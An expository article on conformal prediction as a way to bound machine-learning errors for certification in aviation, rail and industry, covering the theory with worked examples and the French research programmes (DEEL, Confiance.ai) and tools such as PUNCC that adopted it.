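# Conformal prediction for certifying machine learning in critical systems: French industrial research and the limits of the guarantee

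## What does someone certifying machine learning need to know about its errors?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding the errors of a trained machine-learning model without changing the model. It measures how far the model's answers fall from the truth on examples kept out of training, then replaces each answer with a range or a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90% or 99%. French companies and laboratories adopted the method because they wanted to use machine learning in aircraft, trains and industrial plants, where someone has to approve a system before it enters service. That person needs to know how often the model will be wrong and how strong the evidence for that figure is.

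A system is safety-critical when its failure could kill or seriously injure people, wreck equipment or damage the environment. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a procedure in which an outside party confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets its requirements. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a presentation of work at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, describes certification as evaluating an argument that a system, including its safeguards, complies with the regulations. Applicants usually make this argument by following a mature standard. The certifier may be an aviation authority or, on the railways, an independent assessor, who can ask for more evidence if unconvinced by the file.

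### Why learned models do not fit the standards

Conventional software suits this way of arguing. Engineers write down what the system must do, refine each requirement until a programmer can implement it, and keep a record linking the requirements to the code, so an assessor can check what any piece of code is for. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, relies on this traceability and on intensive testing.

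A training procedure produces a learned model by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match a collection of labelled examples, so nobody writes the model's rules. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper published in March 2021 by a working group in Toulouse, explains how this affects certification. The group belonged to DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a Franco-Canadian research project whose French partners are IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute, and ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute, both in Toulouse. Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the national railway company SNCF contributed. Confiance.ai, a separate French programme, also brought companies and laboratories together to work on trustworthy AI for industry.

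The white paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. Even for these, the first step, writing the requirement, is difficult. Suppose a car must detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to what the engineers mean, but the dictionary defines it as "human", which needs a definition in turn, and so on without end. In practice the training examples show what the word is meant to cover. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is then part of the specification and must be as complete, correct and consistent as any written requirement. A large collection of photographs can't easily meet that standard.

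Machine learning also makes traceability and testing harder. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that no human can interpret the individual parameters of a deep network, so there is little to link a requirement to. Software testers also routinely measure coverage, the proportion of the program that their tests have run, which is unrelated to coverage in conformal prediction. The paper explains that this measure is less informative for neural networks because nearly every input runs the same code, and a single test case can reach 100%.

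The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, separates random errors, such as a chip failing at an unpredictable moment, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause in the design. It covers both for hardware but only systematic errors for software, where bugs are fixed by finding and removing them. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned models make random errors too, and that their specifications should therefore include an acceptable error rate, much like the failure rate specified for a hardware component. The randomness comes from which images the model receives, since a trained network normally returns the same output every time for the same image.

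Someone certifying a model needs to convert its error rate per image into failures per hour, which depend on how often the model is used. The white paper gives the example of a recognition model that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. It would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it has an obstacle to recognise every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it has one an hour. The rules for large transport aircraft allow the loss of a function such as flight control no more than once in a billion hours. If a model's error rate is far above what the system can tolerate, the designers have to add a safeguard that does not depend on the model. If the two are of the same order, the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes both count towards the risk. Only when the model's error rate is far below what the system can tolerate are the existing standards enough on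 their own.

The certifier needs to know the error rate in operation, but a test only measures the rate on a test set. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between errors on the training data and errors on new data. This bound has to hold for every setting of the parameters that training might have reached, so it requires a great deal of data. For a deep network with a complexity of 100,000 on the theory's scale, Delseny and colleagues calculate that bounding the gap at 0.00001 would take around 10¹⁵ training examples. They judge the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice. The common form of conformal prediction needs much less data because it fixes one model first and then studies that model's errors on fresh data.

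### Why a confidence score is not evidence

Many models already attach a number to each answer that looks like the probability of being right. Detectors that find railway signals in images from a forward-facing camera in a train's cab are one example. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers from SNCF, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry, among others, tested such detectors as a possible aid to drivers on France's secondary lines, who still have to read signals beside the track. For each image, a detector returns boxes around the signals it has located, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 is easily read as a 90% chance that the detection is correct.

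In a typical classifier, the last step is a function called softmax, which makes the network's raw outputs positive and scales them to add up to one. The resulting scores obey the arithmetic of probabilities, but softmax does not tie them to how often the network is right. Delseny and colleagues warn that reading such a score as confidence is usually wrong unless somebody has taken particular care.

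A confidence score should be calibrated, meaning that about 80 out of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were overconfident. A small five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while the average confidence of a 110-layer network on the same images was well above its accuracy. This is partly due to how networks are trained. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its objective by raising the scores, and it does so whether or not accuracy on new images also improves.

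A certifier cannot correct for the error by discounting every score, because models are not always overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar kinds of data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images, but its confidence and its accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average. Rescaling the raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data cut the gap to 1.6 points. But on badly corrupted images, the same kind of correction left another new model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without it.

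Object detectors add their own difficulties. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, post-processing turns the network's underconfident scores into overconfident ones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, reports that miscalibration can also vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors give no score to objects they miss, which would include a missed signal.

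*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) observes that better-calibrated scores are useful but do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. Even if an engineer gets the railway camera's scores right, they mainly concern whether there is a signal in the box and leave open whether the box's edges are in the right place.

### What conformal prediction promises

The edges of the box matter because another component uses the box to recognise what the signal shows. If the box cuts off a lamp, that component gets an incomplete image of the signal. The designer would rather have a somewhat larger box that encloses the whole signal.

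The enlarged box is a **prediction set**, the output of conformal prediction. For a model that predicts a temperature, the set is an interval, and for one that names a type of signal, it is a list of types. The user chooses an **error rate**, α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the truth. **Coverage** is the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. Its target is 1 − α, so an error rate of 0.1 sets a target of 90%. For the camera, a miss means some part of the signal lies outside the enlarged box.

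To work out how much to enlarge the boxes, the engineers need a **calibration set** of n labelled examples that were not used in training. Here, the examples are images on which people have marked the true position of the signals. The engineers compare the detector's boxes with the true ones and use the errors to set a margin large enough for the chosen rate. This is different from calibrating a confidence score. The white paper had already mentioned conformal prediction in 2021 as an alternative to trusting raw scores that needs a separate dataset but no retraining.

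An earlier and smaller railway study, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* by Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), shows how much difference the margin can make. The target was 90%, but the detector's original boxes enclosed the entire signal in only 10.6% of cases. Enlarging the boxes raised this to 92.1% with one type of margin and 89.4% with another. These figures count only signals that the detector had found, and a box that falls one pixel short on one side counts as a failure, so the 10.6% is not a detection rate. The conformal margin can correct boxes that are too small, but it can't recover signals that the detector missed.

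The promise behind the margin fits in one sentence: if the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. In symbols,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new image, Y the true box and C(X) the prediction set. The inequality holds for any model and any number of calibration examples. A poor detector does not break it, but pays with wide margins. The probability is an average over many possible calibration sets and new cases, so it is not a statement about one particular image, and a measured coverage of 89.4% on one test set does not contradict a promise of 90%.

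Examples are **exchangeable** if every order of them is equally likely. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, nothing marks out the new image as the one that came last, so the errors measured on the calibration images are a fair guide to the error on the new one. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, although they are not independent, since dealing one ace leaves fewer aces to come. Calibration images taken in daylight and a new image taken at night are not exchangeable.

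Statisticians also call the method **distribution-free** because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of the data. The errors can follow a bell curve, be lopsided, or be mostly tiny with a few enormous ones. Some statistical estimators already used in aircraft do need such assumptions. A Kalman filter, for example, can estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and also outputs a region of uncertainty around its estimate, but its behaviour depends on what its designers assume about the noise. Delseny and colleagues note that confidence in these filters rests on detailed statistical knowledge of satellite positioning errors, gravity and the ionosphere. Engineers have no comparable model of the errors a neural network makes in locating the edge of a railway signal, and conformal prediction does not require one.

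Conformal prediction still requires the calibration images and the images met in service to come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, or at least to be exchangeable. Andéol and colleagues explain that they built a French dataset because most national railways have their own mix of signals. A margin calibrated on French lines is therefore not guaranteed to hold on another country's network, though the calculation would run there without any sign of trouble.

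## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into a guaranteed bound?

The engineers sort the detector's errors on the calibration images by size and use one of them as the margin around a railway signal. Most of the theory concerns which error to pick. Engineers mostly use **split conformal prediction**, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the general idea to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues in the late 1990s. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the early results in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on the subject.

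### The calculation, with 19 errors

Split conformal prediction has five steps.

1. Train a model, or take an existing one, and change nothing in it from then on.
2. Choose a **nonconformity score**, a number measuring how badly a prediction fits the true answer. The simplest is the absolute error, the distance between the two.
3. Compute the score on each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
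5. For a new case, put into the prediction set every possible answer whose score does not exceed q.

When the score is the absolute error, the last step gives an interval from q below the model's prediction to q above it. Andéol and colleagues note that if the model already exists, as it did in the railway study, the engineers need only the calibration data, not the data used to train the model.

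Suppose a detector predicts where the left edge of a signal lies in an image, and people have marked the true edge on 19 calibration images. The errors in pixels, already sorted, are

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 30.

For an error rate of α = 0.10, the position is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and the 18th error is 15 pixels. If the detector puts the edge of the next signal at pixel 412, the prediction set runs from 397 to 427. For α = 0.05, the position is 19 and the margin doubles to 30 pixels because of one bad image. For α = 0.04, the position is 19.2, which rounds up to 20, but there is no 20th error. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) sets the margin to infinity in such cases, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but the set is useless, so very low error rates need large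 calibration sets.

The conformal rule multiplies the target by n + 1 rather than n because the new case belongs in the list of errors too, as Paoletti (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*. Nobody knows the new case's error yet, so the method gives it the worst possible value, infinity. With 19 calibration errors, the list therefore has 20 entries, the last of which is infinite. For a target of 94%, 20 × 0.94 = 18.8, which rounds up to 19, so the margin is the 19th smallest error, 30 pixels. Using only the 19 calibration errors would give a margin of 15 pixels, because 18 of them (94.7%) are no larger than 15.

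The same correction can be written as a stricter limit on the misses in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that choosing q is equivalent to finding the smallest margin whose miss rate on the calibration data is at most

α − (1 − α)/n.

With 19 calibration errors and α = 0.10, this limit is 0.0526, or one miss in 19. At α = 0.05 it is zero, so the margin must cover all 19 errors. At α = 0.04 it is negative, so no finite margin can satisfy it.

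### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on the rank of the new image's error. If someone marked the true edge on the new image too, there would be 20 errors, and we assume for now that no two are equal. Nobody changed the detector after seeing these images, so each error depends only on its own image. If the 20 images are exchangeable, the 20 errors are too. The new error then has a probability of 1/20 of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

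The margin based on the 18th calibration error fails only when the new error is larger than at least 18 of the others, and so ranks 19th or 20th. This has a probability of 2/20, or 10%, which is the error rate the user accepted.

The general case works the same way. Let k stand for ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, so that q is the k-th smallest calibration score. If the new score does not exceed q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. If it does exceed q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is k + 1 or higher. So the new score is within q exactly when its rank is at most k, which has a probability of k/(n + 1). The prediction set contains every answer whose score is within q, so it contains the true answer with the same probability:

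P(Y ∈ C(X)) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds because rounding up never decreases the numerator. The guaranteed coverage is an average over calibration sets, so the margin from one set of 19 images may cover somewhat more or less than 90% of future cases.

Rounding up adds less than one to the top of the fraction, which also limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Lei and colleagues proved this upper bound:

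P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

If no two scores are equal, coverage can exceed the target by at most five percentage points with 19 calibration examples, and by at most a tenth of a point with 999. This limit prevents conformal prediction from reaching 90% coverage by returning enormous sets that contain the truth every time.

The 19 errors above include several ties because they were measured in whole pixels. The lower bound still holds when there are ties. If equal scores are ordered at random, every rank is again equally likely, and a new score equal to q counts as covered whatever its rank. So ties can only raise coverage, which is the safe direction for a certifier, but they can raise it past the upper bound. A detector that was always off by exactly three pixels would get a margin of three pixels and cover 100% of cases, even with a target of 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give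 a version of the upper bound that allows for this by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

### What a bad model costs

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the errors. If each of the 19 errors were ten times as large, the margin would be 150 pixels, but the errors would stay in the same order, so the coverage would still be at least 90%. A weather model that predicted 12 °C every day of the year would get a valid interval, one that contained the temperature on 90% of days, but it would be too wide to be useful.

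Lei and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations where they built intervals around several regression methods, each with 200 examples. In their hardest setting, with 2,000 input variables, all of the methods predicted very badly, but coverage was still almost exactly 90%, as in the easy settings. The length of the intervals closely followed the size of the methods' errors. A certifier who sees only a coverage of 90% therefore learns almost nothing about the model's quality, and should ask for the width of the prediction sets.

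The proof requires the model to be fixed independently of the calibration data. Errors on the training examples cannot be used, because training adjusts the model to make those errors small. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals based on training errors can fall far short of the target coverage. A large neural network, for example, can bring its training errors close to zero, and its margin would then be close to zero too.

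Engineers can break the same condition less obviously by measuring two detectors on the calibration images, keeping the one with the smaller errors and using those same errors to set its margin. The chosen detector may have done better partly by luck on those images, so its errors there are likely to understate its errors elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of this in their exercises, as a case where the guarantee no longer applies. The engineers should have compared the detectors on other data and used the calibration set only for the one they chose.

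The training data do not have to resemble the conditions of use. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the training data. A detector trained on photographs of city streets could have a valid margin on French railway lines if the calibration images came from those lines. Unsuitable training data would widen the margin but not invalidate it.

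### How the score shapes the set

The rank argument works for any score, even a poor one, so the designer is free to choose the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider this choice the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score produces sets that are too large or tell the user little.

The absolute error gives every case the same margin. In the example, a large signal a few metres away in good light and a distant one in fog both get 15 pixels. The 90% coverage is an average over easy and difficult signals, so the method may cover the easy ones almost every time and the difficult ones much less often.

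#### Locally scaled intervals

One remedy is to divide each error by the error that was to be expected. A second model, σ(x), estimates the typical size of the first model's error for an input x. With f(x) as the first model's prediction, the score is

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x),

and the interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x). If q is 2, an image with an expected error of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6, and one with an expected error of 12 gets a margin of 24. The second model need not be accurate for the guarantee to hold. If its estimates were all half of what they should be, every score would double, q would double too, and the intervals would come out the same.

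Lei and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated points scattered around a curve, more widely towards the right. Both kinds of interval covered close to 90% of 5,000 new points, but the scaled ones were shorter on average (1.105 against 1.247). The constant intervals covered too many points on the left and too few on the right, while the scaled ones stayed near 90% all along the curve.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes a weakness of scaling. The second model can't use the calibration data, so it has to learn from the first model's errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data. When the first model is a deep network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the second has little to learn from. And if the scatter is the same everywhere, scaled intervals tend to be longer than constant ones, because estimating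 the expected error adds noise.

#### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues proposed predicting the two ends of the interval directly. For a target of 90%, they train a model to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the answer falls below 5% and 95% of the time. The training objective for the upper quantile adds a penalty of 0.95 for each unit the true answer lies above the estimate and 0.05 for each unit it lies below. The total penalty is smallest when about one answer in twenty exceeds the estimate.

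The interval between the two estimates is wide where the data are scattered and narrow where they are not, but by itself it comes with no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Romano and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which the coverage of such networks ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on how they were tuned. The conformal step corrects the interval with this score:

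s(x, y) = max(lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)).

The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign when the answer lies inside. If the interval runs from 40 to 60, a true answer of 63 scores 3 and a true answer of 52 scores −8. The method moves both ends outwards by q, so with q = 2 the interval becomes 38 to 62. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and the correction shrinks them. With q = −3, the interval becomes 43 to 57.

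Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven public datasets, aiming for intervals that contain the true answer 90% of the time. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 20 times, and divided its answers by their average absolute value so that interval lengths could be compared across datasets.

| Method | Average length | Average coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model), constant intervals | 3.06 | 90.03 |
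| Neural network, constant intervals | 2.16 | 89.92 |
| Neural network, scaled intervals | 1.81 | 89.95 |
| Neural network, conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05 |
| Neural network, quantile estimates with no conformal step | 1.49 | 88.51 |

All four conformal methods covered close to 90% of outcomes, but the linear model's intervals were more than twice as long as those from conformalized quantile regression, which produced the shortest intervals on ten of the eleven datasets. On two datasets that count Facebook comments, the random forest version covered more outcomes than required, which Romano and colleagues attributed to ties among the scores. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that conformalized quantile regression typically gave shorter intervals than a rival way of combining quantile estimates with conformal prediction.

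Sometimes an error in one direction is more dangerous than in the other. Underestimating a train's braking distance could cause a collision, while overestimating it wastes a little time. The basic method limits only the total rate of misses to α, so they could all be on the dangerous side. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end of the interval separately and bounds each kind of miss. In their tests, it increased the average interval length for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

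#### Sets of labels

When the model chooses from a list, for instance of signal types, the prediction set is a subset of that list. A simple score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. This probability can be badly calibrated, as long as it puts the cases in a sensible order. Once calibration has fixed q, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.80, the minimum probability is 0.20, so a classifier that gives "stop" 0.55, "caution" 0.30, "clear" 0.10 and all other labels a total of 0.05 produces a set containing "stop" and "caution". If no label reaches 0.20 for an image, the set is empty and therefore misses the true label.

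*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) proposed a score that makes the set grow when the classifier is unsure. The method, called adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. A calibration case's score is the threshold needed to include the true label. For the image above, if the truth is "caution", the threshold has to exceed 0.55, the probability of "stop". If calibration gives a threshold of 0.90, the set for this image is "stop", "caution" and "clear", since the first two total only 0.85. An image with a probability of 0.97 for "stop" gets that label alone. The full method also uses a random draw to decide whether to include the last label, which keeps the sets from being larger than necessary.

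With hundreds of possible labels, APS can produce very large sets, because it must add up many tiny, unreliable probabilities to reach the threshold. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), a 2020 modification, add a penalty to the score for each label beyond the first few, so unlikely labels far down the list get high scores and are mostly left out. Because the penalty is part of the score, calibration accounts for it and the coverage guarantee still holds.

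With all of these scores, the truth is either in the set or outside it. Conformal risk control extends the method to graded losses, such as the share of a signal that a box cuts off.

### Avoiding the split

Examples set aside for calibration cannot be used to train the model. When labelled data are scarce, this may mean a worse model, a smaller calibration set or both, and therefore wider intervals. Several methods avoid this problem, but they need more computing or give a weaker guarantee.

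Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each possible answer to the new case, it adds the pair to the training data as if the answer were true, retrains the model and compares the new example's score with the others. The answer stays in the set if more than a share α of all n + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as large as its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this amounts to a statistical test of each possible answer.

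The 19 errors illustrate the test, although the model is fixed, so there is no retraining. An edge 12 pixels from the prediction has a score of 12. Three calibration errors are at least that large, and counting the new score itself makes 4 out of 20, or 20%. This is above 10%, so the position is kept. For an edge 20 pixels away, the count is 2 out of 20, which is not above 10%, so that position is excluded. Repeating the test for every position gives the same 15-pixel margin as before.

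Full conformal prediction trains a new model for each of these tests, and a continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values. Lei and colleagues try values on a grid, and there are shortcuts for some simple models, but a deep network would take too much computation. The training procedure must also give the same result whatever the order of the examples, which split conformal prediction does not require.

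The jackknife is a compromise. It trains n models, each with one example left out, and measures each model's error on the example it has not seen. The ordinary jackknife then uses these errors to put a margin around the prediction of a model trained on all the data. Lei and colleagues point out that this method has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and that even with unlimited data it needs further conditions on the model. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues fixed this with the jackknife+, which also uses all n models' predictions for the new case, so the interval reflects how much the predictions change when one example is left out. CV+, a related method based on cross-validation, needs less computation because it divides the data into K groups and trains only K models, each with one group left out.

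The drawback is a weaker guarantee, as *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library* (Cordier, Blot and colleagues, 2023) shows in comparing the methods. The table below gives the paper's figures and adds full conformal prediction.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α |
| Full conformal | One for each possible answer, for every new case | 1 − α |
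| Jackknife | n | None |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α |
| CV-minmax | K | 1 − α |

With α = 0.10, the jackknife+ guarantees only 80% coverage. A 90% guarantee requires α = 0.05, which makes the intervals longer. CV-minmax guarantees 1 − α coverage by using the most extreme of the K models' predictions, which also lengthens the intervals. Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux (2023), in *PUNCC*, recommend the jackknife+ when there are too few data to set some aside for calibration.

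Another option is to repeat the split, since a single random division of the data may be lucky or unlucky. Lei and colleagues considered making N different splits, building an interval from each at an error rate of α/N, and keeping only the values that all the intervals contain. This is valid, but they proved that under fairly general conditions the result is wider than the interval from a single split, and they advise against it.

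For a system in an aircraft or a train, the number of models also matters after training. The jackknife+ has to run all n models on every new case, and an assessor would have to examine all of them. Split conformal prediction uses one model, which stays as it was when the engineers tested it, and adds one number, q. Andéol and colleagues use only this form of the method for railway signals.

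## How did French industrial research adopt it, and what tools came out?

Before they took up conformal prediction, French researchers proved a closely related guarantee for aircraft braking distances, in work that appeared in February 2020. By March 2022, DEEL's certification working group was studying conformal prediction, and applied studies with Air Liquide, SNCF and Thales came out in 2022 and 2023. DEEL's researchers also built PUNCC, an open-source library of conformal methods. Confiance.ai played a smaller role, which its public documents only partly record.

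### A safety bound for braking distances

Some aircraft carry a system that uses an estimate of braking distance to warn the crew when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Authorities have validated physics models that calculate this distance, but the models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A surrogate is a small neural network trained to reproduce the results of such a reference model quickly.

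Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) asked how to show that a surrogate is safe, in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*. If the surrogate's distance is too long, the crew may get a needless warning. If it is too short, they may get no warning when they need one. The researchers therefore counted only underestimates as errors. They called a surrogate g safe at level 1 − ε if

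P(g(X) ≥ f(X)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where f is the reference model and X is a set of landing conditions drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a set of slides by Ducoffe (2022), describes the method. The engineers run both models on n independent cases and record the error rate, which is the share of cases where the surrogate gives the shorter distance. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true error rate is at most this observed rate plus a small remainder, unless the n cases happen to be unrepresentative. The probability of that is at most δ, which the engineers also choose.

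A network trained in the usual way underestimates about as often as it overestimates. In the braking test, one such network gave too short a distance in 55% of cases. Engineers can correct this by adding the same amount, called a shift, to every prediction. The smallest shift that removes every underestimate from the calibration data equals the largest underestimate. But the simple bound applies only to a shift fixed in advance, and the engineers choose this one using the same data that they use to estimate the error rate. Ducoffe and her co-authors therefore proved a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

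They trained the networks on 544,000 cases, calibrated them on 181,000 and tested them on another 181,000. After the shift, the surrogate underestimated the distance in at most one test case in 100,000. They could prove only a weaker bound of at most four cases in 10,000, with δ set at one in a billion. The shift also made the predictions less accurate, raising the mean squared error of the conventionally trained networks from between 5 and 6 to more than 100. A new training objective that accounted for the later shift reduced the error to 94.

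Split conformal prediction would choose the same shift if the score were the amount by which the surrogate falls short and the margin were the largest of the 181,000 calibration scores. By the rank argument, a new case exceeds that margin with a probability of at most 1 in 181,001. This bound is about 70 times smaller than the one from 2020, but it holds only on average over calibration sets. The 2020 bound is larger because it gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for the calibration set actually drawn, except with probability δ.

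The braking problem was a favourable place to start for two reasons. The reference model can supply the right answer for any input, so 181,000 calibration cases required only computing time, whereas people have to mark railway signals on photographs by hand. The engineers can also choose the distribution of X, for example by weighting every combination of speed and runway condition in some range equally. Ducoffe warns that the choice of range then affects what the probability means. Authorities want the range to extend beyond the conditions expected in operation, and an error rate averaged over that wider range may differ from the rate on real landings.

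Airbus researchers also pursued formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region. This is a stronger result than any probabilistic bound, but it is hard to obtain for large networks. In one test that Ducoffe reports, on a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, an exact check took 198 hours, while an approximate check took 15 minutes and proved 74% of the cases safe. A statistical bound requires only the network's outputs on a sample, so its proof does not depend on the size of the network.

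### DEEL's certification working group

Ducoffe worked at Airbus and spent half her time on DEEL, so the braking study and the Toulouse project had people in common. DEEL was large by academic standards. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEpendable & Explainable Learning* (2021) gives a budget of €30 million over five years, with 27 partners and 75 people in France and Quebec. DEEL's stated purpose was to give the industrial partners tools for certifying critical systems that contain AI.

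The working group on certification started in April 2019. According to *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022), it brought together machine-learning researchers, specialists in safety-critical embedded systems, and certification experts from aviation, cars, railways and energy. They held 48 sessions to teach one another their fields. The group's white paper of March 2021 lists seven main challenges, the first of which is how to assess a learned model's errors in terms of probability.

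By March 2022, Pagetti had listed conformal prediction as one of three challenges the group had tackled, alongside robustness and explainability, which were already large research fields. Robustness concerns whether small changes to an input can alter the model's answer, and explainability concerns whether people can understand why the model gave that answer.

The group worked on two main examples. One was a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks would replace large tables of precomputed decisions. Like the braking problem, this system has a reference that supplies the right answer. The other was railway signal recognition, which has no such reference. For signal recognition, the group found many sources of uncertainty, including differences between datasets and training choices, and concluded that a well-controlled development process would not be enough. It proposed calculating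 statistical guarantees for the model and combining them with the probability calculations that safety engineers already make.

Pagetti's slides present the 2020 bound as a refinement of the conformal guarantee, but one that needs more samples. So the group knew early on that the standard conformal guarantee was the weaker of the two. It planned to pass its results to the committees writing new standards, including the joint European and American aviation committee, EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34.

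### Why the method suited industry

One of the first applied studies concerned gas deliveries. For *Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction* (2022), Mendil, Mossina and colleagues worked with Air Liquide, which supplies industrial gases to customers across France. Andéol and colleagues, with co-authors from SNCF and Thales, published studies on railway signals in 2023, and researchers later applied conformal prediction to runway detection.

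Air Liquide already had a forecasting model in service when the study began. It predicted each customer's demand for the following weeks as a single figure, with no margin of error. Producing too much gas wastes energy and product, while producing too little leaves customers short. The dispatchers who plan the deliveries wanted a minimum and a maximum, close enough together to be useful. In their August 2022 conference talk, Mendil and colleagues said the low cost of building on an existing model was a substantial advantage in industry, and reported that field testing at Air Liquide was under way.

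In a January 2024 presentation on PUNCC, Mendil and colleagues gave three properties that explain the appeal of conformal prediction. One is that it works as a post-processing step, without retraining the model. This saves money, and in a regulated industry it also means that tests already carried out on the model remain valid, because its parameters haven't changed.

Conformal prediction also works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. One demonstration in the presentation added margins to the predictions of an object detector that the user could reach only over a network connection. A company that buys a detector from a supplier may have similarly limited access. Many other methods of estimating uncertainty are less flexible. Bayesian neural networks, for example, represent each parameter by a range of plausible values, so engineers have to build the uncertainty into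 the model when they train it.

Third, the guarantee holds for a finite sample. The conformal bound applies even when an engineer has only 500 labelled images. Some other statistical methods reach the intended coverage only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the engineer can't tell how close the coverage is with 500 images.

Engineers still have to label the calibration data, which is the expensive part in many industrial settings. The 2024 presentation also lists help with certification as one reason to measure uncertainty, but it cites no certified system that relies on a conformal guarantee.

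### What Confiance.ai contributed

Confiance.ai started in 2021 as a four-year programme with a budget of €45 million. France 2030, the national investment plan, provided its public funding. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* describes it as part of a government "Grand Challenge" on making AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The partners came from defence, transport, manufacturing and energy. DEEL was a separate project, but the two shared people and institutions, and their work is easily misattributed.

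Little is public about what Confiance.ai did with conformal prediction. The clearest use case is the Air Liquide study. The 2022 talk on the study began with a presentation of Confiance.ai. The study's four researchers all listed an affiliation with IRT SystemX, a technological research institute in the Paris region that publishes the programme's results. Two of them, Mouhcine Mendil and Luca Mossina, also belonged to IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse, and a third, Marc Nabhan, worked at Air Liquide.

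PUNCC has mixed origins for the same reason. The Air Liquide paper introduced it as its authors' new library, so its first published use was in a study tied to Confiance.ai. But the 2023 paper on the library credits ANITI, which the state funded through an earlier investment programme called PIA3, and thanks DEEL for its support, without crediting Confiance.ai. Its three authors all worked at IRT Saint Exupéry, and the code is in DEEL's public repository. PUNCC is therefore best described as a DEEL library that Confiance.ai used and then included in its catalogue.

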